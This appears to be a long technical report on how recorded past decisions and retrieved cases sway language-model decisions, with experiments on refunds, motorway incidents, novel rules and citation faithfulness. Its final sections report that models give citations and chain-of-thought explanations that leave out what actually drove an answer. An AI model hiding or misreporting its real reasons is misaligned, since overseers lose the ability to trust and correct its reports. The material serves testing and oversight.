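| Label effect, real policies | 41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | 32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) | not run |
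| Facts contrast, real policies | −26.2 (−40.0 to −12.8) | −21.0 (−35.4 to −9.5) | not run |

The researchers chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, and many of them weren't close calls for the other models. When Luna saw no past cases, its approval rate was between 25% and 75% on only 14 of the 65 requests under real policies. The smaller label effects for Luna and Haiku therefore don't show that these models are better at resisting past decisions.

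Without past cases, Luna gave the same answer in all six tries on 45 of the 65 requests. The label effect on those 45 was still 27.2 points, compared with 45.0 on the other 20, which is close to DeepSeek's figure. Recorded decisions can therefore overturn answers that a model otherwise gives consistently. That should worry an operator more than their influence on requests that the model decides almost by chance.

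Six matching answers don't prove that a request is settled. A model that approves a request 80% of the time will approve it six times in a row about once in four attempts. The evidence for Haiku is weaker because it answered each request only twice without past cases. It gave the same answer both times on 32 of the 34 requests, and the label effect on those 32 was 31.2 points. But if Haiku decided a request at random, its two answers would still match half the time.

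A control room should choose borderline events by testing them on the model it intends to use, because events that drew mixed answers from last year's model may no longer do so with this year's.

### Why supporting facts lower approval

Most of the facts contrast comes from the approvable cases. In a later run, Yao and colleagues compared each set of facts with a search that returned no cases. Approvable cases without recorded decisions lowered the approval rate by 22.3 points. Deniable ones raised it by 6.7 points, but the interval runs from −2.2 to 15.2, so they may have had no effect.

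One possible explanation is that the model learns from the cases what the new request lacks. In all three approvable Steam cases, the customer had played for less than two hours, while the new customer had played for three. Next to those cases, the extra hour stands out as what separates this customer from people with a right to a refund. Lawyers do something similar when they argue that a precedent doesn't apply because the facts differ. This comparison can mislead the model when the difference isn't decisive. The difference isn't decisive here because the policy allows Steam to grant refunds outside the limit.

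The other explanation is a contrast effect. An ordinary essay looks worse after three excellent ones, even if the marker learns nothing new about what an essay needs. Strong cases might raise the standard for approval in the same way. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which language models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones.

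A more benign possibility is that the push corrects mistakes. If the approvable cases help the model notice a real defect in the new request, the model is right to approve it less often. Approval should then fall mainly for requests that ought to be denied.

To check this, three annotators judged 40 of the 65 requests using only the written policy, without knowing how the model had decided. They answered separately, then agreed on a final answer. They approved 19 requests, denied 20, and found that one didn't contain enough information. The facts contrast was −24.6 points for the requests they approved and −23.3 for those they denied. The approvable cases therefore didn't only correct the model's mistakes, since they also moved it away from the human answer on the requests the annotators approved.

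The difference between those two numbers is only −1.2 points, but its interval runs from −25.2 to 23.5, so the push could be considerably stronger in one group than in the other. The annotators were also judging close calls, often under criteria that leave room for discretion, and other sensible people might have reached a different consensus on some of them.

The human judgments can't separate the two remaining explanations either, because both predict that approval will fall for requests that deserve it. Yao and colleagues suggest testing with past cases that qualify for approval under a different rule from the one that covers the request's approvable near-copies. They argue that such cases would reveal nothing the request lacks, so any fall in approval would have to come from contrast. But a case that qualifies under another rule still has something the new request doesn't, and the model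 could notice that too, so the test may not fully separate the explanations.

A tester could instead keep the rule the same and vary how easily the past cases satisfy it. One set could be three customers who played for five minutes, and the other could be three who played for an hour and 55 minutes, all within the two-hour limit. If the model only learns from these cases that the new customer missed the limit, both sets should lower approval by about the same amount. If the drop comes from contrast with the past customers, the five-minute set should lower approval more. Whichever explanation such a test supports, a designer can't assume that a well-chosen case will pull the model towards that case's outcome.

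### With reasoning switched on

Reasoning before answering weakened the pull of the recorded decisions, but most of it remained. On the 34 requests to invented organisations, DeepSeek's label effect was 37.5 points with thinking on and 55.1 with it off, a reduction of 17.6 points (interval 5.9 to 28.1).

Some of that reduction may have little to do with better judgement. Thinking also made the model stricter, lowering its approval rate without past cases from 54.4% to 25.0%, which left less room for a recorded DENY to lower it further. Yao and colleagues also ran each combination only twice per request, and they didn't measure the facts contrast with thinking on.

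Camassa and Shiller found a much larger benefit from reasoning in their experiment with scripted replies, possibly because the task was different. Their instruction had one correct answer, which a model could work out by rereading the instruction, while a refund policy often doesn't settle a borderline case. A model that thinks longer about such a case may find more reasons to treat the past decisions as relevant.

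### Different ways to deliver the cases

The software can put past cases in a message from the user, in an earlier message from the model itself or in the result of a database search. Yao and colleagues tried all three with DeepSeek on the requests to invented organisations:

| Where the past cases appeared | Label effect | Facts contrast |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | +43.4 | −27.9 |
| Model's own message | +46.3 | −32.4 |
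| Search result | +40.8 | −29.4 |

The label effects differ by at most 5.5 points, and all the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, by contrast, moving a one-line instruction to another part of the conversation could change how often models obeyed it by tens of points. A past case isn't an instruction, so the authority of the message that contains it may matter less. These results give operators no reason to expect that merely moving bad precedents from the user's message to a search result will weaken them.

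The layout may still have some influence. The same past cases had a label effect of 53.7 points when they were in the same message as the new request. In that version, their heading was "Similar past decisions" instead of "Similar past cases", and the prompt didn't mention a search tool. These results come from separate experiments that differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which change mattered, if any did. Testing the heading alone would take little effort.

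### Earlier decisions in the same conversation

A model that handles one request after another in a single conversation acquires past cases without a search, namely its own earlier decisions.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with yes-or-no judgments about computer code, forum comments and meals. Twelve models judged each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. In most histories, 90% of the answers were the same. The history moved judgments towards the majority answer by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and a history of "no" had about one and a half times the effect of a history of "yes". DeepSeek's stronger response to recorded denials fits that pattern.

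The effect was more than twice as large, in standardised units, for items on which a model's answers varied when it judged them alone. Choosing borderline requests therefore probably enlarges the label effect too. Temkit's average is also somewhat fragile, because about 7% of the replies contained no clear "yes" or "no", and the effect would almost have disappeared if all of them had gone against it.

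Five points is much smaller than the label effect of 42 points. One reason may be that Temkit built the histories from clearly good and clearly bad items, so the facts changed together with the answers. If seeing good items makes the next one look worse, the facts would have cancelled part of the pull from the past answers.

A smaller run by Yao and colleagues is consistent with this. DeepSeek first decided three clear-cut cases, either all approvable or all deniable, and then a borderline request in the same conversation. It approved the request 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, the opposite of following its earlier answers. But the interval runs from −26.8 to 5.4, so there may have been no effect. Tian, Wang and colleagues found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) that a model's own correct decision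 on one item can lead it to misjudge a similar one.

### Older findings about wrong labels

Earlier research suggested that the answers attached to examples hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models worked examples, usually 16, and replaced the correct answers with random ones. Across 26 datasets, performance mostly fell by five points or less. The examples still helped because they showed the models the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format of a reply.

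Reversing every answer had a much greater effect, at least on large models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues labelled positive film reviews as negative and vice versa, and reversed the labels in other tasks too. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it was mostly giving the reversed answers. The accuracy of small models hardly changed.

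Instruction training seemed to offer some protection against reversed labels. With reversed labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained versions did no worse than guessing. The protection was partial, since guessing is far less accurate than these models could be with correct labels.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer small model, had a similar problem. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave it eight examples before each film review. Its accuracy was 92.5% when the examples had correct labels and 47.4% when the labels were reversed. With reversed labels, it could no longer tell good reviews from bad ones, but it didn't consistently reverse its answers.

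Several differences between the experiments help reconcile these results with a label effect of 42 points. Random labels don't consistently favor one answer, while the three recorded decisions in Yao and colleagues' main experiment were always the same. The older tasks also had an accepted correct answer for each item and no written policy, and nobody had selected the items because a model was unsure about them.

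Accuracy can also hide a large change in decisions. Suppose a model handles 50 requests that deserve approval and 50 that deserve denial, and approves 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. It is right 70% of the time. If three recorded approvals raise both approval rates by 20 points, the model now approves 90% and 50%. Its accuracy is still 70%, because it makes an equal number of additional correct and wrong approvals. A tester who wants to measure the pull of past cases should count approvals or closures as well as correct answers.

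### Short policies and single decisions

Yao and colleagues put the policy in every prompt and never removed or reversed it, so they have no policy effect to compare with the label effect and can't tell whether past cases have more influence than the manual. A control room could measure both effects by running the six combinations twice, once with each version of a rule, for a total of twelve arms. This would also show whether the past cases still matter when the rule gives a definite answer.

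A decision can change when past cases are added and still comply with the policy. Where the rules leave a request to someone's discretion, treating it like earlier requests can be good practice, and many organisations would want their staff to do so. The problem is that the model also followed recorded decisions that were wrong.

The conditions were also much simpler than in most offices or in the HANDBOOK.md tests. The model read five or six criteria and a short list of facts, then made one decision. With a long handbook, a record of exactly what somebody did in a past case might have even more influence, because it is easier to use than a rule that has to be found in a long document. It might also have less, if the handbook contains detailed procedures that leave little to discretion. This experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

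All three past cases in the main experiment had the same decision, but a real search will sometimes return two closures and one open lane. A control room can add mixed sets like this as extra test conditions. Its ordinary search results will probably have smaller effects than near-copies of the new event, because the label effect was much weaker when the past cases came from another request, and weaker still when the new request wasn't one of the selected close calls.

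## Comparing familiar events with unseen ones

In the main experiments on recorded decisions, each request came with past cases nearly identical to it, so the results describe events that closely match a recorded case. Operators often have more reason to worry about events with no close match. When a hydrogen tanker overturns on a motorway for the first time, nobody knows whether the model will follow the manual or a past case that only loosely fits.

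### Three meanings of "new"

So far, "unseen" has meant that the file holds no close past case. An event can also be new because the manual has no rule for it, or because the model's training data contained nothing similar.

An event can be new in one of these ways and familiar in the others. A control room may never have handled a chemical spill, even though its manual has two pages on spills and the internet has descriptions of hundreds. Operators may routinely deal with cattle on the carriageway even though the manual doesn't mention them. If the highway company invented a permit system last month, its rules are new to the model, no matter how often staff have applied them since.

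A tester can read the file and the manual to check them, but most developers don't publish their training data. It is therefore easier to create events that are new to the model than to find them.

Training can influence any decision, so the grid below leaves it out and sorts events by the other two meanings. The examples are invented.

| | The file has a close past case | The file has no close past case |
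|---|---|---|
| The manual has a rule | Batteries on the road. The model has the rule and the cases. Reverse each of them separately. | A chemical spill. The model has the rule, plus remote cases if the search always returns some. Reverse the rule, then add and remove the remote cases. |
| The manual has no rule | Cattle on the road. The model has only the cases. Reverse the recorded decisions and compare with an empty search result. | A hot-air balloon on the hard shoulder. The model has only loosely related text, if any. Change that text and see whether the recommendation changes. |

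Only the battery case can directly test whether the model follows the written procedure or past cases. In the chemical spill case, reversing the rule shows whether the model applies the procedure or recommends what it would have recommended anyway. The cattle case has no rule to break, so a large label effect is not in itself an error.

The balloon is the hardest event to test, because no recommendation counts as following either the written procedures or the past cases. If changing an irrelevant passage changes the decision, the model is relying on text it should ignore. The tester should also count the replies that pass the event to a person.

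An event's cell depends on what reached the prompt. If the manual's page on chemical spills falls just below the similarity threshold, it is left out of the prompt, and the model has no rule for the spill even though the manual contains one. Testers should therefore sort events by the saved prompts as well as by the manual's contents.

### What the search does by itself

A model can seem to treat unseen events differently only because no past case passed the similarity threshold. Its decision then depends on the manual and its training, though its tendency to copy past cases may be unchanged.

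In the invented results for the overturned lorry, the model recommended closure in 90% of runs when given only the manual and in 30% when also given contrary cases. If it behaved the same way on other events, an operator would see closure recommended in 30% of runs for familiar events and 90% for unseen ones. The whole difference could arise because the search finds contrary cases only for familiar events, but the operator might conclude that the model is stricter with unseen ones.

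To check this, the tester can hide the cases for some familiar events. Let $f_1$ be the closure rate for familiar events with their cases, $f_0$ the rate for the same events with the cases hidden, and $u_0$ the rate for unseen events. Then

$$f_1-u_0=(f_1-f_0)+(f_0-u_0).$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the cases, and the second is the effect of everything else that differs between the two groups of events. If hiding the cases raises the closure rate on familiar events from 30% to 85%, and the rate on unseen events is 90%, then the cases account for 55 points of the 60-point gap. The other 5 may have nothing to do with the file, because rare events are often more dangerous than common ones, and a cautious model would close the road more often for that reason alone.

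### The motorway study

The Italian motorway test compares familiar and unseen events in a realistic setting. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received reports of past events and passages from a 600-page manual. Cercola and colleagues tested it on 50 seen and 50 unseen events of each of three types, and scored its recommendations by how closely they matched the manual. They had the impression that the model relied on the manual for unseen events and on past cases for seen ones.

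This is plausible, but the study didn't separate the effect of the manual from that of the past cases, since no run removed or reversed either one. The similarity threshold alone would produce the same impression. The score can't show which source the model followed either. A model that copied the operators would score as well as one that applied the procedure whenever the operators had followed the manual. Copying would lower the score when they had departed from it, but so would an ordinary mistake.

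The seen events also came from the same set as the reports in the case store. Unless the software left out an event's own report, the search could have returned that report with the operators' actions attached. The model could then have copied the recorded answer, which is much easier than handling a similar event. Separate runs without the manual, without the cases and without each event's own report would remove most of this uncertainty.

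### Near-copies and another request's cases

Yao and colleagues compared close and more distant cases. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each of the 65 borderline requests under real policies with two kinds of past case, which were near-copies of the request itself and near-copies of a different request chosen at random under the same policy. For example, a Steam customer's request for a refund on a computer game might appear next to three variants of another Steam customer's request. The run had 5,460 decisions, and the results are in percentage points with 95% intervals in brackets.

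| | Own near-copies | Another request's near-copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label effect | +42.7 (31.5 to 53.4) | +9.0 (0.0 to 16.5) | +33.7 (21.9 to 45.7) |
| Facts contrast | −29.0 (−42.8 to −15.2) | −22.3 (−34.8 to −9.3) | −6.7 (−22.5 to 8.6) |

With the more distant cases, the label effect was about a fifth as large, and its interval includes zero. The facts contrast was about three quarters as large, but that decrease could be due to chance.

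A second result supports the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the near-copies with other clear cases under the same invented organisation's policy, the label effect fell from 41–46 points to 15–23, depending on where in the conversation the cases appeared. The facts contrast stayed at about −30.

These results suggest that most of the label effect needs cases that closely match the request. If the model mainly inferred from three approvals that the shop is lenient, another customer's approvals should have worked nearly as well. They should also have done so under the mathematical model of Tong and colleagues, in which an example's weight doesn't depend on its similarity to the new event. Copying remains a possible explanation, because near-copies share long stretches of text with the request, and induction heads respond to repeated text.

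The facts contrast may be the more surprising result for an operator, because it suggests that the remote cases a search returns for an unseen event can do harm. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek another request's approvable cases without recorded decisions, it approved 24.1 points less often than after an empty search. Another request's deniable cases made no clear difference. Averaged over all three ways of showing the decisions (APPROVE, DENY and none), the facts contrast with another request's cases was still −18.4 points.

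### Why this doesn't isolate similarity

Besides differing in their distance from the request, the two kinds of case contain different facts and can fall under different criteria of the policy, so the experiment compares two whole sets of cases, as Yao and colleagues point out. Near-copies are both closer in wording and more relevant. A decision about a customer with the same complaint is a better guide than one about a customer with a different complaint, so a sensible reader would give it more weight.

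A control room could use two new sets of cases to test whether the model responds to wording or to the facts that matter for the decision. In the first set, the lorry still carries batteries in the same condition, but the road, weather, time of day and phrasing all change. In the second, nearly every word stays the same, but the load is gravel. If the recorded decisions influence the model more in the first set, it is responding to those facts. More influence in the second set would suggest that it is responding to wording. A search that ranks cases by the similarity of their texts would then favour the cases most likely to mislead it.

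Another approach is to change only one feature. Tian and colleagues tested four small models that had correctly released one item and then met a similar item that the policy restricted. They gradually moved a number in the released item closer to the number in the restricted one. Violations rose as the numbers got closer, in all four models and both families of items. This comes nearer to isolating the effect of similarity than replacing whole cases does, but the precedent was the model's own earlier action rather than a record from a file.

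Observations of agents with a memory of earlier tasks fit this pattern but are weaker evidence. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved record's task, the more closely the output of AgentDriver, a language-model driving agent, resembled that record's output. The paper calls this experience-following. But similar tasks often have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory and drove well would also show a correlation. The paper's finding that success was much lower when the memory included noisy records, even for tasks that closely matched a record, is more telling.

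### Clear requests and computed answers

A model's decision about an unseen event may be clear. For example, a first chemical spill may be so dangerous that the model recommends closure every time. Yao and colleagues tested whether past cases still affect such clear decisions, using 72 requests from outside the borderline set. Most were candidates that DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, and twelve were requests that the written rules alone decide.

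None of these requests had near-copies, so each came with another request's cases. The label effect was 4.0 points (interval 0.3 to 7.8), compared with 11.5 for the borderline requests in the same test. The effect narrowly missed the researchers' criterion, with a p-value of 0.0504.

They also regrouped all the requests by how DeepSeek decided them in four new tries without past cases:

| Decisions without past cases | Requests | Label effect |
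|---|---|---|
| Always denied | 44 | −0.3 (−3.6 to 2.7) |
| Always approved | 51 | +9.8 (−0.5 to 22.1) |
| Mixed | 42 | +13.1 (3.9 to 21.9) |

Recorded approvals apparently couldn't get the model to approve a request it had always denied, but recorded denials may have led it to deny some requests it had always approved. Four tries are a weak test, though, and the middle group probably includes some requests that weren't settled.

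An operator can't conclude from this test that clear decisions are safe from the influence of past cases. GPT-5.6 Luna's settled requests still had a label effect of 27.2 points when they came with their own near-copies. Nobody has yet tested DeepSeek with near-copies of requests it decides consistently, though a good search would produce that combination for a clear and familiar event.

Another experiment used 24 invented requests that each take one step of arithmetic to answer, such as counting the days since a purchase against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with three correctly decided cases, and 81.2% when the same cases were recorded with wrong decisions. Accuracy was 12.5 points higher with correct decisions than with wrong ones, with an interval from −1.5 to 31.9. The result is inconclusive because that interval includes both no effect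 and an effect of more than 30 points.

Even a clear benefit from the correct cases would have been hard to interpret. Each past case had the same correct answer as the new request, so a model could improve its score by copying the recorded decision without counting any days. Pairing each request with correctly decided cases that have the opposite answer would remove this shortcut, because copying the decision would then give the wrong answer.

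### When the manual has no rule

How often operators meet something that fits no established pattern depends on how one defines a pattern. *Incident Memory* (Agrawal and Suresh Babu, 2026) grouped incidents in an IT service desk's log by the measurement that raised the alarm, the direction and size of the change, and the time of the week. It then searched each group for sequences of steps that recurred in at least three incidents. It found 39 such sequences, called playbooks, which covered 84.3% of 6,934 incidents that had not been used to find them. The whole playbook appeared in the right order in 75.1% of these incidents, and a substantial part of it did in another 9.2%.

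That leaves about 1,090 incidents, or roughly one in six, without an established sequence. The true share of new problems could be much higher, because the log distinguishes only nine kinds of action, such as reassigning a ticket or consulting the knowledge base. Two incidents can go through the same administrative steps and have different technical causes. The paper is also inconsistent about the uncovered incidents. It attributes about half of them to fingerprints too rare to yield a playbook, but reports that only 0.3% of incidents had no playbook for their fingerprint.

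Incident Memory gives no guidance when it has no playbook. *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach in a system that looks for the causes of faults in cloud software. The system compares a description of the fault with the names of stored procedures and keeps the best matches above a threshold. If there are none, a language model writes a new procedure, with existing ones in the prompt as examples. The paper includes a procedure that a model wrote for input and output errors, which the researchers consider correct in its general direction but "not highly precise".

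"Following the manual" is harder to define for a system of this type, because the model may carry out every step of a procedure that no person wrote or approved. Its content comes from the model's training and from rules for other faults, which serve as worked examples. A manual can thus influence a decision the way past cases do. A tester should label drafted procedures in the saved prompts and analyse those runs separately. Running the drafting step several times for the same event would also show how much the final decision depends on the draft.

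Pei and colleagues injected 90 faults of nine types into a demonstration web shop. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the full system scored 54.1% on average for finding the location and type of the fault. Without the stored procedures, the score fell to 15.4%. But removing the procedures also made the surrounding workflow useless, as the researchers note, so the drop reflects the loss of both. They report only one score for all 90 faults, so we can't tell from it how well the drafted procedures worked. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also long out of date, and a current model would probably do better without help.

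### Rules that go against training

Testing how a model handles situations unlike its training requires a different method. One way is to give it instructions that go against its habits. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 such instructions, half in English and half in Chinese. One asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Others ask for a fixed number of typing errors, or for ten easy questions with exactly five right answers.

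The best model on the English half, OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting, scored 75.7%. Models that reason before answering generally did better. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 54.2% with reasoning and 40.3% without it, and on the Chinese half it scored 70.6% and 43.3%. The version without reasoning ranked fifth among 15 models on IFEval, a standard test of ordinary instructions, but fifteenth here. Skill with familiar instructions is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will handle an odd one. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have fewer such habits.

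In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) examined how this depends on a model's size. They tested five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, all with reasoning switched off. Each model did a familiar task normally and then with an altered instruction. The altered instruction was to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum.

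A model that can't do the task at all would rarely give the usual answer, and might then look obedient. To avoid this, the researchers counted only the items that a model answered correctly under the normal instruction. If $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat y^{s}$ the model's answer under the standard instruction and $\hat y^{ns}$ its answer under the altered one, the failure rate is

$$P(\hat y^{ns}=y\mid \hat y^{s}=y).$$

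The table shows how often a model still gives the usual answer when the instruction calls for a different one. It covers one dataset of each type, and each rate is an average over three wordings of the instruction.

| Parameters | Reading questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
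| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models nearly always gave the usual answer to the reading questions and film reviews, and the largest rarely did. In arithmetic, however, the largest model gave the usual answer more often than the one with 9 billion parameters. The arithmetic column is also the least reliable. The smallest model solved only 8.7% of the 180 problems under the normal instruction, so its rate is based on about 16 problems. In addition, any number other than the original answer counts as a success, even if it isn't double the original.

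Wording mattered a lot for the mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the model with 9 billion parameters failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. So a control room that runs a small model on its own computers should try several wordings of a new rule before concluding that the model can or can't follow it.

Both studies use instructions that go against a model's habits, so neither strictly tests novelty. Many new procedures cover situations where the model has no habit to overcome. For example, a rule about which of two unfamiliar depots to call probably conflicts with nothing in the model's training, so it may be easier to follow than these results suggest. A rule that reverses common practice on dangerous loads may be about as hard to follow as the instructions in the studies.

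### Building a set of unseen events

The best comparison tests the model on the same events twice, once with closely similar past cases in the file and once without them. The report, the danger and the relevant procedure stay the same, and only the file changes.

Removing cases at random won't make an event unfamiliar, because similar cases will remain, as they did when Hu and colleagues left out random sums. A control room should withhold every case of one type, such as all the chemical spills, and then run the search to confirm that no similar cases remain. The types should be fairly broad, because a case filed under "tanker accidents" may also describe what operators did about a spill.

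Withholding cases by date is closer to real use. The tester keeps only the cases from before a certain day and tests the model on later events. Many of those events will still resemble cases in the remaining file, so the tester has to sort them by similarity. If the manual changed in the meantime, the old cases record decisions made under an old rule. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents attempted tasks that they could hardly do without experience from an earlier one. Valid experience made those tasks possible, but much of the benefit disappeared when the experience was out of date. Agents that had used a tool more often also relied on their experience more. The tester can avoid confusing the effects of unseen events and outdated cases by choosing a cut-off date with no rule change near it.

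The rule should be one that the model can't supply from training, which is why HANDBOOK.md used altered handbooks. The American emergency guide gives distances of 25 and 500 metres for lithium batteries, so a test manual could require a closure of 340 metres in one version and 420 in another. The tester should first run the events without the manual. If the model never recommends 340 metres in those runs but does with the manual, the figure almost certainly came from the manual. If it still recommends 500 with the manual, it is relying on training, and the failure rate used by Farajidizaji and Raina can measure how often that happens.

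The last step is to compare the manual's effect on familiar and unseen events. Let $M_f$ be the change in the closure rate when the tester reverses the rule with the close cases in the file, and $M_u$ the change when the close cases are missing. In the invented swap test for the lorry, reversing the manual changed the rate by 20 points. Suppose that without the cases it changes the rate by 75. Then

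$$M_u-M_f=75-20=55,$$

so the manual has 55 points more influence when the event is unseen. If the search returned no cases at all for the unseen version, the simplest explanation is that the manual no longer had a competitor. To find out whether remote cases compete with it too, the tester can repeat the unseen version with three of them in the prompt.

This comparison needs more runs than a simple swap test because it combines four rates. With 100 runs per arm and rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 20 points, compared with about 14 for a simple swap test. Reducing it to 14 takes 200 runs per arm.

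## Checking the model's explanation and citations

An operator can ask a model which source it followed by writing a prompt that requires a reason and a page reference with every recommendation. This takes far less work than the many runs of a swap test. But a stated reason can agree with the policy without fully explaining what drove the decision, as the Steam refund showed.

A model's stated reason can have influenced its decision only if the model wrote the reason first, and even then it may not have. A reason written after the decision may still be accurate.

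### Correct and faithful citations

Suppose the control room's manual has two paragraphs relevant to the overturned lorry. Paragraph 12 requires closure for battery loads, and paragraph 3 requires staff to keep a lane open wherever they safely can. The operators kept a lane open in all three past cases. A model that copies them recommends an open lane and then cites paragraph 3 because it fits. A supervisor who looks up paragraph 3 will find that it supports the recommendation.

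The tester then changes only the three recorded decisions, making each one closure. The model now recommends closure and cites paragraph 12. Both paragraphs were in the prompt both times and each citation fits its recommendation, but the recorded decisions determined which paragraph the model cited.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) drew the distinction between correct and faithful citations that Abbas and colleagues later used. A supervisor can check in the manual whether a citation is correct, but needs an experiment to find out whether it is faithful. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model settles on an answer and then finds a passage that agrees with it.

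Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with one passage, added it to the end of another passage and asked again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, 12% cited the altered passage when it was a random one, 57% when it was a relevant one that the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

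Khan and Bhuyan used the same method for their example about the Joker and added a control without the planted phrase. The third type of passage needs careful scoring because the model was already citing it, so the control rate is 100% if any citation counts. For relevant but ignored passages, the control rate is zero, so the planted phrase accounts for the whole effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, that effect was 9.1% to 14.8% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles and 2.9% on a set about other web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but they come from a different model and include answers that didn't repeat the phrase.

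Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more innocent explanation, that the model may have cited the altered passage because it was following the prompt literally. The prompt told it to answer from the passages, and after the edit the altered passage contained the phrase. Even then, the citation shows where an answer's wording appears, which may not be where the answer came from. According to Abbas and colleagues, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found something similar inside an 8-billion-parameter model, where shallow heuristics produced the citations in parallel with the answer.

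Automatic checks are little help. Usually, a second program judges whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues replaced facts in the passages, then tried this check on claims where the model still gave the original fact from its training. Qwen2.5-7B made 35 such claims, and none of them cited a passage that contained the claimed value. The checking program still rated their support slightly higher than that of claims taken from the passages, and it did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

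The researchers explain this result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail on ordinary text, but it doesn't explain this result, because the cited passages here disagreed with the claims. The checking programs seem to have missed the altered values. A supervisor would notice if the model recommended a closure of 500 metres and cited a page that prescribes 340, but would not object if it recommended an open lane and cited paragraph 3, which does support one.

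### Reasons that leave out the cause

Experiments on written reasoning usually add a hint to the prompt and look for cases where it changes the answer but doesn't appear in the explanation. In an early study, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features, such as a pattern in the position of the answers, to prompts with worked examples. According to Young's (2026) summary in *Lie to Me*, these features systematically changed the models' answers, and the explanations never mentioned them. Worked examples are similar to past cases, so this result is relevant to the control room.

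In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions and gave them to two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length wasn't a sign that an explanation was complete.

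Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also scored the same cases with a keyword search and had a panel of three other models judge the unclear ones.

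| Content of the hint | Runs in which the answer switched | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contain this answer | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
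| A stolen answer key has this answer | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The first hint is the closest to a recorded decision, and it had the lowest acknowledgment rate when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses. The other scoring method nearly doubles that rate and ranks a different hint last. The results may differ partly because a keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the answer depended on it.

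Chance may also have lowered the first figure. Models sometimes switch answers by chance, and these switches make up a larger share of the total when a hint is weak. In a sixth condition, Young only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to it in 3% of runs. If chance caused as many switches in the first row, models acknowledged the hint in about half of the cases where it had an effect, rather than 35.5%.

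DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the model may have changed between the studies, so no single percentage describes how honest a model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so operators can't look up a figure either.

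Someone who reads only the final answer will miss even more. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning of the models Young tested about 87.5% of the time, but in their answers only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) found no acknowledgment of the hint in either the reasoning or the answer in 11.8% of 10,506 cases. A control room should therefore save the model's reasoning, if the provider makes it available, along with the one-sentence justification.

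A model may omit an influence from its explanation without trying to hide it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases many sentences, so that no single step depends on it. A model may also leave out helpful information because it seems unremarkable. Young cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A past case supplied by the operator's own software looks like helpful information, so a model may not mention it.

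### Hints that arrive as search results

Most of these hints were part of the question, whereas a model usually gets past cases from a search. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested both placements. They gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, along with information about the user's views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some versions stated the user's preference directly, and others contained only material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

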